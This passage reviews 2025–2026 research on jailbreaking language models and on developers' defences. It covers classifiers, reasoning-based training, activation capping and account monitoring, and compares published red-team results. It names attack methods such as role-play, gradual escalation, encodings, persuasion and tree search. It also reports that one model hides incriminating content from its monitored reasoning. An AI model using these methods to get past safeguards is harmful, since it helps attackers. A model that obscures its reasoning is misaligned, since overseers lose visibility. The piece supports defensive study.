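In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (October 2026), Wei, Lee and Erichson tested how much of a successful conversation an attack needs. They took successful attacks of up to five turns, removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the target wrote new answers. If the shorter version scored about as well as the original, the attack could work without the removed messages.

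The effective horizon is their term for the smallest number of final messages that passes this test. If the original attack scored v at turn j, and replaying only the last k messages scores ṽₖ, the effective horizon is the smallest k for which ṽₖ ≥ v − ε, where ε is a small permitted loss. Dividing it by j gives the share of the conversation that was enough. If a five-turn attack needs only its last two messages, for example, the share is 0.4.

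The researchers tested attacks by X-Teaming and by TROJail, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, on 200 goals. For two-turn attacks, the average share of messages needed was 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail. Since the share for a two-turn attack can only be 0.5 or 1, the last message alone was enough in more than half of them. For longer attacks, the average was around 0.5 to 0.6. Few of X-Teaming's five-turn attacks had succeeded, so the researchers repeated that test with 1,500 goals. The 111 successes had an average share of 0.51, or between two and three messages out of five.

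This supports the sceptics on one point, because an attack that depended on careful preparation from the first message should usually have failed once its first half was removed. The measured horizons may be slightly too short, though, because each is defined as the shortest replay that works, and a target's answers vary from one run to the next.

But the study does not show that the advantage of a conversation comes from repeated attempts, because it did not compare conversations with repeated single prompts. Most of the longer attacks also still needed more than one message. Wei, Lee and Erichson point out that the attacker may have needed the removed messages to find the later ones, which it wrote after reading the target's earlier answers. In that case the early turns help the attacker work out what to ask, even if they do little to prepare the target. The study also did not measure Crescendo,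 which might lose more of its effectiveness without its opening because its later messages refer to what the target has already written.

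## Developers' defences, 2025 and 2026

Even a model that nearly always refuses can fail against someone who keeps trying. In 2025 and 2026, developers worked on models' refusals and added protections outside the model that may block an answer even if an attacker persuades the model to give it.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, single techniques that unlock a wide range of forbidden requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that they focused on these jailbreaks because one leaked answer would rarely be enough to make a chemical or biological weapon. Making one takes many steps, and someone without training would need correct, detailed help with most of them.

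The "constitution" lists in ordinary language what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives an example in which the rules allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. A model with no refusal training writes requests and answers in every category. The researchers translate and paraphrase this material, rewrite some of it in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks, including some that run over several turns. They then fine-tune two language models on the results and a large amount of harmless text. One model checks what the user sends, and the other scores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data.

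To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it over two months and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed answers to all ten questions and nine of which showed answers to more than six. When the answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report showed more than five.

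The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks that much will stop many attacks without being good at recognizing them, so the trial was weak evidence about how well a usable system would work.

Willison also objected to the target, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues' results partly address this objection. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all of their reports. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is only about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). But a real attacker could look up a missing step elsewhere, or already know it.

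Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. In an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreaks, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

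In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Role-play, often placed in the system prompt, was among the most successful strategies.

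The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have retrained them once it noticed an attack.

### Judging the whole exchange

The 2025 system checked the user's message and the model's answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request through harmless text, so the input looked innocent until the model put the pieces together. In the other, the model answered in disguised language, which looked innocent to a classifier that had not processed the message explaining the disguise.

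Such tricks make the model less competent, which gives some protection. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. The loss varies between tricks, so attackers could probably find versions that do less damage, which is a concern.

The new system uses a single "exchange classifier". It checks the user's message, then checks the answer as the model writes it, taking the preceding conversation into account. This should also help against gradual escalation.

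Running a larger classifier on every answer increased the computation needed for the safeguards by half, so the researchers split the work into two stages. A lightweight first check covers all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier. The first check never refuses anything itself, so it can be oversensitive without annoying users. In the final system, this check is a probe, which needs very little extra computation because it uses the internal activity the model already produces as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the software then combines the two scores.

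The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost of the safeguards | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
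| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost. According to Anthropic, the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because the tests found so few vulnerabilities that chance could explain the differences between the rates, and they used different models and partly different questions. Anthropic also claims an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%. But when the researchers rebuilt the earlier design for comparison, it refused only 0.073%, so little of that drop comes from the new design.

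Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute showed that attackers can also automate attacks on classifiers.

A classifier of this kind covers only the subjects in its constitution, which in these tests were weapons capable of mass casualties, so it is not designed to catch a role-play prompt that produces hate speech. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's own testing, Davies (2025) reported that breaking a model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

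### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

Rules for computer security are harder to write because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same work whether the person wants to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that sort security requests into four groups. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware. High-risk dual uses include developing a working exploit, which security professionals also do in their jobs. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other available models can already find, and benign uses include debugging.

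Anthropic set its classifiers to block more than the prohibited and high-risk requests it wants to stop, because a classifier set to block exactly those would mistakenly let some through. As a result, Anthropic's classifiers also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin.

Because of the margin, a request that gets just past the classifiers will probably be a low-risk one, and the answer will be little use for an attack. A narrow jailbreak might still unlock one harmful task, and a universal one would cross the whole margin. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the end of June.

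Users with legitimate requests get more refusals as a result. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected the extra refusals to frustrate people. During the model's suspension that month, the company trained another classifier to stop a technique that researchers at Amazon had reported. The classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases but also flags routine coding and debugging more often. Blocked requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer.

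OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported that the model's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models, and it let users retry a prompt on a less capable model. The figure does not show how much of the blocked activity was actually harmful.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good classifier will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million conversations are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 95 malicious conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms will be correct.

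Catching the five missed attacks would hardly change that proportion, but reducing the false alarms would raise it much more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system refused, the classifier would wrongly flag about 500 conversations, and 16% of its alarms would be correct. The number of attackers in this example is invented, but the same problem arises whenever harmless users vastly outnumber malicious ones, which is why developers work so hard to cut false-alarm rates by fractions of a percent.

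The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. A user who is wrongly refused one answer can rephrase the question or ask elsewhere. But if the developer in the first example closed an account after every alarm, it would shut out about 105 innocent users for each attacker.

### Training models to reason about the rules

A classifier may stop an answer, but it doesn't make the model any harder to persuade. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes a way to make the company's o-series reasoning models themselves more resistant. The method trains the model directly on written safety rules. In earlier methods, developers used such rules to decide which answers to reward, and the model had to infer the rules from many examples.

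OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not trained for safety. It puts the relevant rules in the system prompt and has the model reason about them before answering. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. It then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the rules and work out how they apply. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the second model's scores serve as the reward for using this reasoning better.

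In principle, reasoning about safety rules before answering addresses what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization, because a model that first interprets an unfamiliar request can apply the rules to its meaning. In one of OpenAI's examples, o1 decodes a disguised message in its reasoning, recognizes that the user wants to avoid the police, and refuses.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks while still answering harmless questions that sound alarming. This matters because a developer can easily improve either quality by sacrificing the other. But o1 differed from those models in many ways besides its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much that training contributed. In the TEMPEST replication, the reasoning version of Kimi K2 did much better than the ordinary one, but that comparison has the same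 weakness.

Greater general ability does not seem to be enough to make models resistant to jailbreaks. Davies found that scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance (R² = 0.097), and attributed the improvements in resistance to engineering work on safeguards.

OpenAI still relies on reasoning as a defence in its newer models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that reasoning lets models follow OpenAI's policies and resist attempts to get round them. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without its classifiers or other production safeguards, so they measure the model's own resistance.

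One test used fixed prompts that other models had written to break earlier OpenAI models. Half came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Another test used attackers that adapted over several turns, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts, which is a demanding measure when that number is large. These attackers were quite different from those used in training, so the results are some evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks. Astra also scored 99.99% on OpenAI's test of the instruction hierarchy. But OpenAI had trained Astra both on attacks written by other models and on reasoning, and the results don't separate the effects of the two.

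Reasoning takes extra time and computation, and gives attackers something new to imitate, as Ye and colleagues' attack showed. It may also become less useful for monitoring the model, so developers cannot assume it will reveal when something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there.

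### Keeping the assistant's character steady

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, searched the internal activity of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) for signs that another character had replaced the usual assistant. They had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. They then averaged the model's activity over its answers in each role, which gave a vector, or list of numbers, representing that role.

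In all three models, the researchers found that these vectors differed most between roles resembling an assistant, such as consultant or reviewer, and fantastical ones, such as bard or ghost. They defined the "assistant axis" as the model's average activity when it answers as itself minus its average activity across the roles. A model's position on this axis measures how closely its current activity resembles its normal assistant character.

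Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with coding or writing. They moved well away from it when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness, even though none of these users was attempting a jailbreak.

The model's position depended mostly on what the user had just written, though that in turn depended on the earlier conversation. The content of the latest user message predicted the position quite well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous answer (R² = 0.10). So the model did not simply move further with each turn. In one test, Qwen began in the role of a dishonest information broker, returned to its normal range after a series of practical questions, and then refused the next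 harmful request about half the time.

*ContextEcho* (2026) did find changes in long coding sessions. It measured the manner of models' answers rather than their internal activity, and found that some of the 23 models it tested changed substantially while others hardly changed. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary did not reliably restore the assistant's manner, but a single reminder largely did. However, a change of manner is not necessarily dangerous.

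Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one message and a harmful request in the next. The further its answer to the first message was from the assistant character, the more often it complied with the second, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The choice of role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

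To limit the movement, the researchers used "activation capping", which changes the model's internal activity as it writes:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity at one layer of the model, v is the direction of the assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If v has a length of one, τ is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3 along v, which raises the position to 5. The researchers applied the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

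They tested capping with persona attacks from Shah and colleagues' collection. Without capping, these attacks produced harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It also improved responses in individual conversations with simulated users in distress. Llama had encouraged one user's suicidal thoughts, but with capping it identified the danger and suggested contact with other people.

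A 60% reduction from those starting rates still leaves roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks working. The reduction may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best settings using the same attacks they used to measure it. They did not test frontier or reasoning models, and they describe using the method in a real product as an open problem. Capping might make a model worse at helping novelists, since requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant character, and the ability tests did not cover fiction. Capping may also do little against Crescendo, whose early messages are often the kind of factual question that keeps a model in that character.

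### Watching accounts over time

The defences described so far work within a single conversation, so they can miss an attacker who splits a harmful goal across several sessions. Developers can look for this because they know which account sent each message. Searching for a jailbreak also tends to produce a series of failed attempts, which would be a reason to investigate the account.

In 2025, Anthropic proposed looking more closely at users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, and updating the classifiers if it found a weakness. For Fable 5, it also analyses patterns of misuse after the event. OpenAI's "safety context" system combines warning signs from different conversations. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

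Repeated alarms would be much better evidence than a single one if the classifier's errors were independent. Suppose a million people, 100 of them attackers, each have three conversations screened by the classifier from the earlier example. With independent errors, about 86 attackers would set it off all three times (0.95³ × 100), but only about one innocent user would (0.01³ × 999,900). In practice the errors are not independent, because a toxicologist or security researcher asks similar questions every day, and if the classifier misjudges one of their conversations it will probably misjudge the next. Repeated alarms would therefore flag these professionals along with the attackers.

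A developer can partly solve this by checking who its users are. Anthropic expects to block high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access to people it can trust. But these checks take time and require users to give up some privacy, and attackers can still open new accounts or move between companies that do not share records.

These defences don't help once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, because the user controls the software and can leave out the classifiers, the capping and the monitoring. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

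## How current models fare in published tests, 2026

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none worked reliably. The same month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks of the model's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing. These results are compatible because the two groups used different attacks and had different access to the system. Most published tests of recent models differ in similar ways, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which attacks were used and what access the testers had.

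### One message or a whole conversation

The broadest comparison of models comes from Cisco, a networking company. Cisco also sells AI Defense, a product for protecting AI systems, so it benefits if buyers worry about the models. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts (30,090 in total) and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers.

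Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time, and multi-turn attacks 7.9% to 88.3%. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
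| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The two columns rank the models differently. GPT-5.4 resisted single prompts almost as well as Claude Opus 4.5, but multi-turn attacks worked on it more than twice as often. Amazon's three Nova models were much easier to break with a single prompt than in a conversation, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all. The Nova results reverse Cisco's earlier finding for eight open-weight models, where multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

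A buyer therefore can't infer one rate from the other. The study doesn't settle the dispute over whether extra turns help in themselves, because Conley and Chang don't say whether they matched the goals or the number of messages between the two halves. They also don't say whether people or a model wrote the attacker's messages. The rates are per attack, and each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher than these rates.

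With about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, a measured rate of 13% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Eight of the 15 models, including all five Claude models, had rates between 7.9% and 16.2%, so their order is mostly uncertain. The true margins are probably wider, since attacks in the same conversation are not independent.

Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategies. Role-play had the highest average success rate across the models, at 29.9%, so it still worked more than three years after the first DAN prompts. Gradual escalation of the Crescendo type had the lowest, at 20.0%. Misleading the model about the context, rephrasing a request after a refusal, and splitting a request into parts fell in between. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of strategy. Within each strategy,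 the rates for the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

The two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, with and without reasoning, provide some of the best evidence so far that reasoning helps a model resist attacks. Turning reasoning on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks and reduced that of single-prompt attacks by about 10 percentage points. Because the model and the test were the same, this is a cleaner comparison than the one between the two versions of Kimi K2 in the TEMPEST replication. Even with reasoning on, more than four in ten multi-turn attacks on Grok succeeded.

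Many of the goals in this test were fairly mild. The single prompts succeeded most often on requests for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on requests about murder, 48.0% on those about branded content and only 3.7% on those about bomb threats, though none of these categories had more than 75 attacks. Conley and Chang deliberately included prompts known to work well, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary hostile messages succeed. They took the success labels from Cisco's existing records without rechecking them.

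### Known techniques in new combinations

Timm and colleagues, working with the non-profit FAR.AI, asked how cheaply someone could find a universal jailbreak by combining known techniques. They assembled 67, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. The collection includes role-play, false claims of authority, text encodings and invented earlier turns in which the assistant complied. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which the researchers tested 1,000 picked at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

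All these attacks were static, meaning they did not change in response to the target's answers. Some included a second message, but the researchers wrote it in advance.

The 360 requests had much more serious goals than most of Cisco's and were divided equally among five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, on all 72 requests for that subject. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests on one subject.

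| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The costs are for random search by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an actual attack would cost. Finding a jailbreak for cyberattacks alone cost $24 for Grok 4.5, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists.

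Finding none in 1,000 random tries shows that working combinations are rare for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not that there are none. If 0.3% of the 100 million combinations worked, or 300,000, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰).

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's choices. The expert favoured techniques that usually work and left out ones that usually don't, without tailoring the choices to any model. Random attacks and the expert's attacks did best on the same subjects, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

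Newer models were not always safer. The expert's choices included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more on every other subject. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, had none on any subject. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. Since those defences stopped the same attacks that succeeded against Grok and Gemini, other developers could probably do much better with existing methods.

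The researchers left out attacks that repeatedly query the target to find a weakness. These cost more to run but can be more effective against well-defended models. In February 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute demonstrated an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems.

*aiXamine* (2026), a benchmark published in August, shows how much adapting an attack can matter. It scores models' resistance to two sets of fixed attacks and to PAIR, the adaptive attack that Russinovich and colleagues compared with Crescendo. The best possible score is 100.

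| Model | Two sets of fixed attacks | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.7 and 99.7 | 99 |
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 and 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 and 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 and 97.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 and 96.2 | 20 |

All five models look safe against the fixed attacks, but their results against PAIR vary widely. PAIR rewrites a single prompt rather than building up a conversation, so the differences come from repeated, adaptive attempts, not multi-turn priming. Qwen's high score is consistent with the finding that open-weight models are easier to compromise, because the test uses only prompts and doesn't cover attackers who alter the model itself.

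### When the attacker adapts

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests covering 55 kinds of harm, and uncensored versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models wrote the attacks. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful.

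In the strongest attack, a tree search, the attacker model wrote several versions of a prompt, kept the ones that got the most harmful answers and developed them further, for up to three rounds. A second attack reworded each request once, using a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority or a hypothetical situation, without feedback from the target model's answers. The third used fixed disguises, including encodings and DAN-style role-play.

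| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Franco also ran PAIR on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with success rates of 7.7% and 4.7%, but completed only part of those tests.

The disguise figures are per attempt, with six disguises for each request, so they are not directly comparable with the tree search rates. But even if each success involved a different request, the disguises would have worked on only 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, still far below the rates for tree search.

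Some of the tree search's advantage may come from extra tries rather than adaptation, as in the multi-turn studies of 2025. The search sends several prompts in each round, while the persuasive attack gets only one try. Just over half of the successful searches on the two Fable models worked in the first round, when the attacker had learned little or nothing from the target.

Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models but did worst overall. Tree search and persuasion together succeeded 8.2% of the time on Fable 5.1, compared with 2.7% on Fable 5 and 5.8% on Opus 4.8. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others and used a newer attacker model, which may have made Fable 5.1 look worse. Franco therefore trusts the direction of the change from Fable 5 but not its exact size. The newer attacker is unlikely to explain all the differences between the two Fable models, since tree search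 succeeded less often on child-safety requests against Fable 5.1 (5.5%) than against Fable 5 (10.2%).

Each model had different weaknesses. Opus 4.8 was the most vulnerable on cybersecurity, where tree search and persuasion succeeded 9.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1. The gap may reflect the wide safety margin Anthropic put around such requests when it released Fable 5. Fable 5.1 did badly on psychological manipulation, where attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time, while Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, at 21.7%. An overall average would hide these differences from an operator who cares about one kind of harm.

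Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the prompts in the two main attacks, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Among prompts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, so Fable 5's advantage nearly disappears. Fable 5 keeps its advantage against persuasion, which succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5, 3.1% on Opus 4.8 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion.

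That conclusion depends on what an empty reply means. Models normally refuse in words, so an empty reply may mean that a separate classifier blocked the answer, which would protect the public just as well as a refusal by the model. Leaving out the empty replies also means comparing the models on different sets of prompts, and the prompts left out for Fable 5 may be the ones that were most likely to work.

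Attacks that work on one company's model may do badly on another's. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) found in *ContextualJailbreak* that 40 priming attacks developed on an open OpenAI model worked 70% of the time on GPT-5 but only 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7.

### Experts with time and inside knowledge

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how much work it takes to break a system. By December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so a pass-or-fail test would not have distinguished the models. Answers obtained with the jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

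The best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse, using a publicly known technique. Getting the second to answer took more than seven hours and a new technique. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

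The figure comes from one pair of unnamed systems and one subject, which developers defend unusually well, so it is weaker evidence of a general trend than that wording suggests. The institute reported much less progress on other subjects. It also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, so the effort needed depended heavily on the developer. Even so, seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a novice, who would probably take far longer.

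Later tests of OpenAI's models focused on cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn sessions where the model used tools. None of the 1,500 static combinations FAR.AI tested was a universal jailbreak for the same model.

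Testing of GPT-5.6 followed the same pattern. The institute and OpenAI held several rounds, and OpenAI tried to fix the problems found in each round before the next began. The experts found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

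OpenAI gave these experts three kinds of help that a real attacker would not have: the exact wording of its policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on how its classifiers had labelled each attempt. With that feedback, a tester can see which layer stopped an attack and change only the part that triggered it. An outsider sees only a refusal and may lose the account after too many attempts. The reported hours therefore probably underestimate the time an equally skilled outsider would need, though outsiders can also take months and share what they find.

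The choice of cybersecurity also matters, because the institute found that jailbreaks are usually easier to find outside biology. OpenAI's own tests are consistent with this. The monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The test examples were deliberately hard, so these figures are not estimates of performance on ordinary traffic.

### What developers' own tests add

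Developers can test parts of a system that outsiders can't switch off or inspect. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability.

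With the safeguards on, the attack solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI added more protections. The first figure is a better measure of how the system handled a new attack, because OpenAI already knew about the attack by the second test. Four private companies also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI reported that it had addressed all their findings before the launch.

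OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a multi-turn test like the one it later used for GPT-6 Astra. The test ran without production safeguards, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls these results "directional rather than definitive", partly because a single mistake by the automatic grader can make a model fail. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 200, a model that never gave harmful help would still fail a 100-attempt test 39% of the time (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

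None of the outside tests described so far covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models in December 2026. The closest models with outside results are Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, which Feng and colleagues attacked with a model trained for the purpose. The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 suggests that results for one version may not apply to the next.

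### Why the results differ

The four main outside tests did not even measure the same thing.

| Test | Attacks | Goals | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conley and Chang | Single prompts and adaptive conversations | Broad, many of them mild | Share of attacks that succeed |
| Timm and colleagues | Static combinations | Weapons and cyberattacks | Number of universal jailbreaks |
| Franco | Static, persuasive and adaptive | 55 kinds of harm | Share of attempts that succeed |
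| UK AI Security Institute | Experts' own attacks | Mainly biology and cybersecurity | Time to a universal jailbreak |

Results for Claude Opus 4.8 depend heavily on the measure. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it. To count, one fixed technique had to work on at least 75% of the requests on a subject. Franco's tree search got harmful answers to 667 requests, but the attacker could write a new prompt for each request, and each success counted separately. The first measure suits dangers like biological weapons, where an attacker needs many correct answers, while the second is more relevant to harms that take only one, such as a piece of propaganda.

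The choice of goals in a test also determines which defences it covers. Developers build their classifiers mainly for weapons and cyberattacks, so the model's own training may be the only defence against a request for a manipulative message. This may partly explain why FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, while the model gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of Franco's misinformation attacks. A model can look safer than it is for everyday misuse if a test covers only the gravest subjects, or more dangerous than it is if the test consists of mild requests.

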